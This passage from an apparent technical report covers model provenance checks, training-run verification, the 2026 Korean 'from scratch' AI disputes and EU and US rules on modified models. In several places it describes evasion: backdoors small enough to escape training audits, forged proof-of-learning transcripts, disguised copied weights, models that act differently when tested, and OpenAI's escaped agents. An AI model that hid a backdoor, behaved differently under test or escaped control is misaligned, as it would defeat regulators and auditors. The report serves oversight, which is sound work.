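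*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that the student's outputs are independent of the secret key. This is a much better test than asking whether two models write alike, because neither a similar style nor shared human-written data should produce a preference tied to the key. Watermarked answers copied onto the web could still produce one, so the mark can show that the company's text reached the student, but not who put it there.

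*Watermark Basins* (2026) tested a newer detector on 1,200 students of 24 designs. It detected 45% of them at a p-value limit of 0.001, compared with 1.3% for an older method. In another test, with a looser limit of 0.05, it detected 96% to 100% of each teacher's students. A watermark can't help with answers that someone collected before the company turned it on, and Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove it.

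### Recomputing parts of a training run

A developer can misreport how it trained a model without meaning to deceive anyone. According to its documentation, Pythia 2.8B deduped, a model popular with researchers who study training, was trained on data without repeated documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model with both Pythia training orders and found that it matched the order for the data with repeats (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

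That check was possible because the Pythia developers had published their data orders. A fuller check uses the whole training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and the saved checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and the result would not match exactly. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that runs from different random starting weights end at different but equally valid weights. But retraining a short stretch from a saved checkpoint on the same data should produce the same weights, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

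*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed using such stretches to show that a party had really done the computation behind a model. The auditor restarts from a saved checkpoint W₀, trains on the data listed for that stretch and compares the result Ŵ with the next saved checkpoint W:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / (average of ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖)

If both versions moved a distance of 10 from W₀ and ended 0.3 apart, the error is 0.03. The auditor can set the tolerance by repeating an honest stretch of training a few times.

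The scheme's developers argued that faking a transcript would take as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon found ways to do it with less. A forger could choose supposedly random starting weights close to the stolen model's, or construct training examples that push the weights towards it. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to false proofs that require little computation as an unsolved problem.

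*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how to prevent both of those attacks. The developer must compute a hash of the entire dataset and use it to generate the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character of the data completely changes both, so a dishonest developer can't choose convenient starting weights or design an example around when the model will see it.

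They also found a cheap way to check every stretch without retraining. Like the palimpsest test, it uses the fact that models remember recent text best:

memorisation = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the training text)

Suppose a model's loss on held-out text stays at 3.20, while its loss on one training text falls from 3.21 before the stretch of training that supposedly included it to 3.10 afterwards. The text's memorisation, which is the held-out loss minus the loss on that text, rises from −0.01 to 0.10. If the texts listed for a stretch show no such rise, the model probably didn't train on them during that stretch.

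In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, this method exposed checkpoints the researchers had made by blending two others. It also detected runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the listed data. The new checks use 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any stretches of training the auditor recomputes.

Finding undeclared data is harder, because the auditor can't test whether the model memorised texts that nobody has listed. Extra data changes the weights, so the auditor can detect it by recomputing the stretch of training where it was added. If a run has 18 stretches and the developer added data to nine, recomputing five at random will include an altered one more than 98% of the time. If only one is altered, the chance is 28%. An unusually large change in the weights may point to an altered stretch, but Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few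 stretches would escape detection. Their method can't detect the small amount of data needed to plant a backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

### Recording the run as it happens

Developers are also reluctant to hand over a transcript, because it contains their data, methods and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore argues that the verifier must work without direct access to the data. For example, the developer could give the verifier only hashes, and supply the matching files on a secure computer that both sides trust.

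*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record that the developer builds during training and an outsider can check without seeing the method. For every update, the record contains hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The system repeats a random sample of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. If it repeats 1% of them, a developer who cheats on 300 updates has a 95% chance of being caught, while one who cheats on a single update has a 1% chance. The fingerprints also reveal any change made to the weights between updates, unless the change is spread over many weights.

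For a model with 2 billion weights, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and increased memory use by a factor of at most 1.11. That is far less overhead than a full cryptographic proof adds, but the largest commercial models are much bigger. The fast version also relies on a small, disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. A regulator dealing with a well-funded developer might not accept that assumption. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that replaces the assumption with a cryptographic proof.

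*SciCheck* recomputes short stretches of the training run and statistically tests whether the whole run looks like a genuine result of the declared procedure. Both systems need the developer to commit to a record before or during training, so they can't verify most models already in use.

A genuine record also doesn't reveal who wrote the training data. A developer could declare every text truthfully and still fill the dataset with a competitor's answers. If the developer discloses the data, Liu and Sharma's system lets an outsider check whether it contains a particular text, so the competitor could search for answers from its own logs. An exact match would be strong evidence that the competitor's text was used, but the search would miss answers that the developer had reworded before training.

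## How disputes over a model's origin were argued and settled

In January 2026, two South Korean companies had to defend the origin of AI models they had entered in a government competition. Both disputes began when outsiders compared the models' weights with those of Chinese models. Upstage answered with its training records, and its accuser apologised. Naver Cloud admitted that part of its model came from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government eliminated Naver Cloud from the competition.

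The competition is part of a national project that began in June 2025. The project aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* gives the entry rules. A team had to design and pretrain its model from scratch in Korea, without fine-tuning a foreign one, and the model had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models. The government wanted protection in case an American or Chinese company raised its prices or withdrew a licence. Five teams took part, and the ministry planned to eliminate one in January.

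### The similarity score behind the Solar Open dispute

On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that his main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation parameters.

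A language model rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP layer, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a normalisation parameter. Solar has 4,096 of these parameters at each of these points. They typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training, so their cosine similarity between two models is misleading.

Suppose one model has the parameters 1.18, 1.18, 0.82 and 0.82, and another has 1.18, 0.82, 1.18 and 0.82. Both lists have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, and you can't use the positions of the high numbers in one to predict their positions in the other. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 4. Each list, treated as a vector, has a squared length of about 4.13, so their cosine similarity is 4/4.13, or 0.969. Subtracting the mean from every number gives (0.18, 0.18, −0.18,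 −0.18) and (0.18, −0.18, 0.18, −0.18), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

The same thing happens with thousands of parameters. For two long, independent vectors with mean m and standard deviation s,

cosine similarity ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

With m = 1 and s = 0.18, this is again 0.969, almost exactly the figure Ko reported. Subtracting the means before computing the cosine similarity gives the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two models' parameters are high and low in the same places.

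Sionic AI later withdrew its technical conclusion in a reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The reanalysis gives the original similarity as 0.99 instead of 96.8%, but the objection applies to both figures, since a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean is enough to produce 0.99. It also adds a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air and an unrelated model, which the original analysis did not include. The table shows each pair's results at the layer where its cosine similarity was highest.

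| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and its base | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Sionic AI also compared each of 47 layers in Solar with each of 47 in GLM, in case someone had moved them. The cosine similarity averaged 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. The Pearson correlations averaged 0.013 and 0.011, respectively. If Solar were an ordinary fine-tune of GLM, each of its layers should resemble its counterpart far more than it resembles the other GLM layers.

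INTELLECT-3's perfect correlation would mean little if its developers had frozen these parameters. Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed over 90% of the values in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% from layer 13 onwards. So the correlation survives some training. But INTELLECT-3 is a light fine-tune, and Upstage reports training Solar on nearly 20 trillion tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much correlation would remain if a developer started from GLM's weights and trained on that many tokens.

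A copier could also hide such evidence, without changing the model's output, by rescaling the normalisation parameters and adjusting the weights applied after them to compensate. The near-zero correlation therefore removes Ko's evidence of copying but doesn't prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI agrees and recommends HuRef and REEF, two of the fingerprinting methods described earlier. Independence tests on the much larger weight matrices would be better still, and anyone can try them because both companies have published their models' weights.

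### Upstage's training records

Upstage responded within a day. Its chief executive presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 watched a livestream, according to Digital Today. The curves he showed, as described by KoreaTechDesk, had Solar's loss starting high and falling gradually, while its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose steadily. A model that starts from another model's finished weights should already predict text well, so these curves bear directly on whether Upstage had copied GLM's weights.

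The company chose which of its own records to show. An audience can see whether a loss curve looks plausible, but not whether it belongs to the released model. Letting an outsider repeat a short stretch of training from one of the checkpoints, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, would have been a stronger check.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. The chief executive said that the parameters Ko had compared made up only about 0.0004% of the model. That figure is correct, since Solar has 48 layers with two sets of 4,096 such parameters in each, or about 393,000 of its 102.6 billion weights. According to Digital Today, he added that the remaining 99.9996% was completely different from other models. This doesn't follow, because the figure only shows how little of the model Ko had compared.

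Upstage also compared the vocabularies. Solar's has 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Upstage called this a 41% overlap and said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. But 80,000 tokens are 53% of GLM's vocabulary, so the percentage depends on whose vocabulary you divide by. Vocabulary overlap is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can give a copied model a new tokenizer or train an independent model with a borrowed one.

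The designs resemble each other, and Upstage is open about it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 among the models its designers studied. For each token, Solar uses 8 of 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, plus one shared expert, which the report describes as close to the designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Other choices differ, such as the size of the experts and the absence of ordinary dense layers at the start. These differences make a simple fine-tune implausible, because fine-tuning doesn't change the shape of a model's matrices, but they don't rule out a copy that someone has cut up and rebuilt, as Meta did with its own Llama 3.1 8B to make a smaller model.

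Ko apologised on January 3, after a three-day dispute. He said he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before doing further checks. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that Upstage advanced to the second round on January 15. Kim (2026) reports that Upstage scored 69.9 points in that round's evaluation, just behind SK Telecom's 70.6.

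The ministry had one criticism. According to a translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the expert evaluators faulted how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their references, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether the companies passed. Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face to help people run Solar, and it corrected the licence notice after the accusation.

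GLM-4.5-Air did influence Solar in one documented way. Upstage used answers from it and two other models to train a classifier that estimates how hard a question is, then used the classifier to choose training data. The *Solar Open Technical Report* also says that Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of training text with an earlier model of its own and other openly licensed models. None of this involves copying weights, so the tests that Ko and his critics argued about could not detect it. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry required random starting weights and a fully traceable training run, so a team could learn from foreign models' answers and still count as independent.

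### The Qwen encoder in Naver Cloud's model

The next accusation came within days. Developers found that the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X model, which turns images and video into vectors that the language model can use, had weights closely matching those of a Qwen model. Naver Cloud did not dispute the match. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of 98.98%.

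The second figure makes this much better evidence than Ko's. The Pearson correlation between Solar's and GLM's parameters was near zero, but here the two models' weights were high and low in the same places, which should not happen if two encoders were trained from separate random weights.

Naver acknowledged using the outside encoder and defended it as an engineering decision. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to the brain, and said it had developed the language model itself and had its own vision technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* cites industry sources who put the encoder at about 12% of the model's parameters. Critics replied that the encoder does some of the brain's work, because it also determines which visual information matters, and that the model's future might depend on Alibaba's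 licence, the kind of risk the project was meant to avoid.

On January 15, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement, although the company had passed the benchmark tests. It also eliminated NC AI because of its benchmark results. The dispute had shifted from where the weights came from to what the rules allowed. A week earlier, a ministry official had told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

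The ministry's explanation left the rule unclear. In Inven Global's translation, the vice minister says that using outside encoders is common, and that the problem was Naver's use of the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. That suggests an encoder that Naver had trained further might have passed. But The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes him as saying that a team using open source must completely clear the weights and retrain with its own data. By that standard, any encoder that started from Qwen's weights would fail, even after further training.

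The difference matters because Naver says it did train the vision encoder. According to the company's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it can learn Korean landmarks, cultural objects and script. The ministry's description better fits the audio encoder in a smaller Naver model that also handles sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reports that the team trained that model's vision encoder but kept a pretrained audio encoder frozen. The vice minister said that Naver's own technical report had stated that it used the weights as they were, for both video and audio. He may have had a different version of the report. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* instead says the ruling concerned weights that Naver had fine-tuned.

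The weight comparison can't show which of these accounts is right. A correlation of 98.98% could easily result from fine-tuning, which often changes weights only slightly. An exact match would be good evidence of frozen weights, and an auditor could check for one by subtracting Qwen's encoder from Naver's, matrix by matrix. The comparison did reveal that Naver had used Qwen's weights, which Naver's report left unclear. The report's passage on the vision encoder says that the model adopts Qwen2.5-VL's architecture but doesn't mention its weights, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that Naver had borrowed only the design.

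Naver also told the ministry it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this, because the evaluation was already under way. It said Naver had not asked about outside encoders beforehand.

Experts disagreed about whether the rule made sense. In Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University calls the decision predictable, given the project's aim of avoiding dependence on foreign technology. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that the legal right and practical ability to modify and run the model are what matter. By his test, reading Qwen's licence would be more important for an auditor than comparing its weights.

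The ministry promised more detailed criteria for later rounds, with scores that reflect how much of the training a team did itself. Naver declined to compete again. By June 2026 it had built its own vision encoder, which it announced in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). Nam reports that at the end of September the government was reviewing whether to hold the project's final evaluation.

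### When the developer denies copying

The Korean disputes ended quickly, partly because one side in each gave way. In a dispute from July 2025, neither side did. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, which compares models by the spread of their attention weights across layers, reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. It concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen's weights. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

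Like Ko's 96.8%, the score of 0.927 has to be compared with scores for unrelated models. Unlike INTELLECT-3, Pangu also differs greatly in structure from its alleged parent, so a known fine-tune would be a poor guide to the score expected if the accusation were true. A better control would be a model that someone had openly converted from an ordinary design to a mixture of experts and then trained for a long time. Huawei denied the accusation without giving outsiders a training record to check.

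An admission can settle a dispute over a model's origin even without a good test, as Mistral's did for Miqu-70B. If the developer denies copying, an accuser with access to both sets of weights should run an independence test before going public. A developer that did start from random weights can answer with early checkpoints if it kept them. Upstage had its checkpoints ready within a day of the accusation.

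## What regulators could learn about differences between versions

The Korean ministry had to decide where a model's weights came from. More often, a developer openly updates its own model, and the regulator has to decide whether the update needs a new safety assessment. The rules in the European Union and three American states mostly base this decision on computing power, test results or the developer's own judgement. None of them specifically requires a comparison of the two versions' internals.

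### When a changed model counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class for the most advanced models. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

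Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and every version the developer later makes from it counts as the same model, even after another year of fine-tuning. The developer must still assess risks continuously, but releasing an update doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

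A company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

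Hardly any fine-tune comes close to this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. If a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train all its weights on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Minder and colleagues examined models that had each learned false facts from 40,000 documents. Even at 1,000 tokens per document, that is 40 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion needed.

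The European Commission uses a compute threshold to decide whether a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider. It chose compute because developers can estimate it easily, but it calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. A fine-tune far below the threshold can add a backdoor or remove a model's refusals, and the company that made it would have none of a provider's duties. The original developer has to account for such changes in its own risk assessment.

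### Reusing safety evidence

Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Before releasing a model, these signatories must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report must describe in general terms how the model differs from the company's others, and how its versions differ in their risks and safeguards.

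The company must update the report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One such reason is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances, such as the tools it can use. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of changes to the report.

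A company can do less work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, and the company must know enough about it. It can then treat the new model as similarly safe for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
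- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The company knows of no difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents for such a model either.

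The last condition gives companies a reason not to compare the two models' activations, because they may find differences they then have to explain. Samwald and colleagues limit the problem by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty, but a margin on benchmark scores does little to account for changes that the benchmarks don't measure. Requiring an internal comparison before a company can claim the exemption would remove the incentive to avoid one.

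It is also unclear how the code would have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Flattering users is a propensity, and the update changed it. But every company must assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Public mental health is just an example of a risk that companies should consider adding. OpenAI would have had to recognise sycophancy as a large-scale risk, and measure it, before the change could count as material.

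### The "substantially modified" test in American states

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't become a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

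A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to qualify. Its transparency reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They don't have to list what is different from the previous version, and a rise in sycophancy would probably be outside their scope.

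The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same test, and the developer again sets the criteria. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

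The Illinois General Assembly copied the test too, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether it applied its own criteria for a substantial modification. The auditor would therefore need evidence of internal changes only if those criteria include them.

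| Rule | What matters | Who judges it first | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, change by the developer | It is the same model, under continuous assessment | The developer | None specific to the change |
| EU guidelines, change by another company | More than a third of the original compute, as an indicator | The company making the change | A compute estimate |
| EU code, updating a report | A material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | The developer | Mostly behaviour; internal evidence could help with propensities |
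| EU code, reusing evidence | No higher scores and no known difference that raises the risk | The developer | Benchmarks, and whatever the developer has looked for |
| California, New York and Illinois | A substantial modification | The developer, using its own criteria | Whatever those criteria specify |

Evidence from inside a model is most relevant to the EU code's rule on propensities. Tests usually reveal a model's capabilities if it performs at its full ability, but its propensities are harder to judge from answers alone because it may detect that it is being tested and answer differently.

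### Korean models built on Chinese ones

Fine-tunes too small to trigger legal duties can still matter to a government when there are many of them. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports a count by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Between January and August 2026, Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen was the base of 864 of the models.

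An industry official quoted by Lee worried more about dependence on Qwen than about leaked data. If Alibaba changed its licence, or a government imposed sanctions, companies that had built on Qwen could be in trouble. A government would also want a list of models derived from Qwen if someone found a flaw in it, because fine-tunes can inherit the flaw.

These figures depend on the lineage that developers disclose. The three shares add up to about 100%, which leaves no category for models of unknown origin, although Horwitz and colleagues found that these were the majority on Hugging Face. Although the headline refers to services, the count covers published models, some of which may have hardly any users. Because the weights are public, a government could take a random sample of these models and run the neuron-matching test against the most likely base models. That would show how often developers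 leave out or misstate a base model.

### Who can make the comparison

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* later set out detailed rules. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

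The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, which should cover recording activations and steering. It can also require the same access as the developer's employees. All of this access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months.

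A comparison needs earlier versions, which the regulation doesn't mention. But the Commission's guidelines treat all the versions a developer makes from one pretraining run as a single model, so a demand for access to "the model" could arguably cover its old checkpoints. A developer might dispute that reading, and might also have deleted the checkpoints. If the base model belongs to another company, the Commission would have to ask that company separately.

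Outside evaluators hired under the EU code have a weaker position. Developers should give them activations, logits and a version with few safeguards "as appropriate". Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most evaluations. The version with few safeguards would be a useful reference for studying what safety training changed. The previous release is not on the list, so evaluators should ask for it when they negotiate.

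In Illinois, auditors can see everything reasonably necessary to check compliance, but state officials receive only a redacted report. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to provide an old model version or access to activations.

Everyone else has only the public interface, which lets them compare versions' answers and watch for unannounced changes. Once the developer withdraws the old version, they can no longer query it. Anyone who might want to compare versions later should therefore run a fixed set of prompts on each one and save the answers, along with the log probabilities if available.

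### Comparing weights without handing them over

A regulator that stored copies of a frontier model's weights would become a target for thieves. The simplest alternative is for the regulator's experts to work at the developer's offices. The Illinois law already lets a developer insist on this and restrict note-taking and copying. The experts can bring their own software, run it on the developer's machines and take away only a short summary. Many comparisons suit this arrangement because their results are short. Bulut reduced a weight difference to one page, and an independence test produces a single p-value.

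On-site inspection protects the weights, but it doesn't guarantee a useful investigation. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents on site, for example, could not query the main model. The developer also controls the machines, so it could give the experts the wrong checkpoint.

The experts can use secret prompts to check whether the public service runs the same model as the checkpoint they inspected. They record the checkpoint's output probabilities on site, later send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts, and test whether the results match. The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the prompts. A mismatch might come from different chips or software, so the experts should first measure how much results vary between machines that run the same weights.

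A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor, would reduce the need to trust the people who run the machines. It runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs a statement of which program ran. Two rival companies could load their weights into the same enclave and receive only the result of an independence test. Some AI chips already offer this feature, but none of the comparison experiments described earlier used it. Both companies would still have to trust the chip's maker and rule out tampering by whoever has physical possession of the chip.

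To use cryptographic proofs, the developer publishes a hash of each version's weights, then proves that an agreed calculation on those weights gave the reported result. The regulator can check the proof without seeing the weights. Liu and Sharma's record of a training run comes closest, but only its slower version uses a full proof. The distance between two sets of weights would be one of the easier results to prove. Proving that someone correctly trained a crosscoder on 100 million tokens would take far more computation.

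Proofs and enclaves both work best for a calculation that the parties have agreed on in advance. But experts searching for unexpected changes choose each step after seeing the last result, so for now they have to work on site.

### What a version-difference report should contain

Developers' release notes and system cards already describe some differences between versions, but each developer decides what to include. A standard report would let a regulator judge how thoroughly someone had looked for differences. The table below shows one possible format.

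| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | Hashes of the checkpoints, the training between them, and how the auditor confirmed which one the public uses |
| Reference model | The last fully assessed version, as well as the previous release |
| Inputs | Which texts, how many, who chose them, and which languages, tools and system prompts they cover |
| Method | Layers, settings, the number of candidate differences, and how many recurred in a second run |
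| Ordinary differences | What the same method finds after a harmless update |
| Planted changes | How many deliberately hidden changes the experts found |
| Confirmed findings | How often each version shows the behaviour, on prompts that played no part in the search |
| Unconfirmed findings | Internal changes with no difference in behaviour so far |
| Blind spots | What the comparison could not have found |

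Including the last fully assessed version in the comparison stops changes from adding up unnoticed. Ten updates that each raise the rate of some bad behaviour by one percentage point look negligible individually, but the total increase is ten percentage points.

To measure what the method misses, a few of the developer's staff train small changes into copies of the new version, and the experts search those copies without knowing what to look for. If the experts find few of these planted changes, a short list of findings for the real update is not reassuring.

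### A hypothetical example

Suppose a developer plans to replace version 4 of its assistant with version 4.1, which has had more preference training. This example and its numbers are invented.

The regulator's experts run both versions on the same web pages and chats, and train a difference autoencoder with 4,000 features. They do the same for a control, a copy of version 4 given the same amount of harmless extra training. They estimate how much each feature affects the model's predictions and set a threshold that only 1% of the control's features exceed. About 40 features should exceed it even if the update is harmless. They find 60, so perhaps two thirds of these reflect only extra training.

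A second training run finds 45 of the 60 again. The experts sort these into 12 groups, write down how each should affect the model's answers, and test all 12 predictions on new prompts. Because they are testing 12, they accept only p-values below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Three of the results show how the findings can differ:

| Behaviour | Version 4 | Control | Version 4.1 | p-value, version 4 against 4.1 |
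|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tables | 100 of 500 | 105 of 500 | 200 of 500 | Below 0.001 |
| Agrees with a user's false claim | 40 of 500 | 45 of 500 | 75 of 500 | About 0.0005 |
| Answers a dangerous chemistry request | 20 of 500 | 21 of 500 | 25 of 500 | About 0.45 |

The tables are a real but harmless difference. Agreement with false claims has nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%, and the control shows that extra training alone doesn't explain it. The chemistry result is harder to interpret. Steering with the feature makes version 4.1 answer far more of these requests, so the feature does affect refusals, but without steering the two versions' answers hardly differ. Five hundred prompts are too few to settle this, since the experts would need about 6,700 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. The report should list the chemistry finding as unconfirmed, and the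 regulator could ask for the larger test before release.

The experts also found three of five planted changes, which is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The problems they could miss include flaws that version 4 already had and backdoors whose triggers were not in the texts.

Under the rules described earlier, further preference training uses too little compute to make version 4.1 a new model in the EU. If the developer's framework counts only higher scores on dangerous tasks as a substantial modification, the American laws would not require a new transparency report. Under the EU code, the regulator could argue that the rise in agreement with false claims is a material change in the model's propensities. The developer would probably reply that the rise doesn't create a systemic risk. Comparing the versions can measure the change, but it can't determine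 whether the change is material.

### Whether to require such reports

The best argument for requiring these reports is that only the developer has everything needed for the comparison. It holds both checkpoints, knows what training came between them and can make a harmless control. A legal duty would also stop developers from deleting old checkpoints that a regulator might want later. The reports could save work too, because a developer with good evidence of what had changed could focus new tests on those changes and reuse more of its earlier results.

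The main objection is that the methods are immature. Most of the evidence comes from small models with flaws that researchers planted. Jiralerspong and Bricken's results varied between training runs, and very few of the features they flagged led to clear findings. A law that named a particular method could force developers to keep using it after researchers found a better one. Regulators therefore have good reason to specify what a report must disclose, such as controls and planted changes, and leave the choice of method open.

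False assurance is a more serious danger. A regulator with a long technical report and no alarming findings may be tempted to skip other tests, even though the comparison could have missed a backdoor. Counting how many deliberately planted changes the comparison finds helps, but a developer's staff can plant only the kinds of change they think of. A clean report alone should therefore never exempt a model from other tests.

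Developers would also object that the differences between two versions reveal how they train their models. The EU code addresses this by having developers give the AI Office an unredacted report in confidence, and the Commission's outside experts must protect what they see. The American laws let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, so the public might learn little from a version-difference report even if regulators learned a lot.

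The cost depends on how often developers release updates. A large company could easily afford a crosscoder comparison on the scale of Jiralerspong and Bricken's, but frontier models are much bigger, and skilled people would have to check the findings. Doing this for every minor update could take safety staff away from more useful work. It would cost much less to run a quick comparison of outputs for each update, and a full internal comparison only when the quick one finds something or when the developer wants to reuse old safety evidence.

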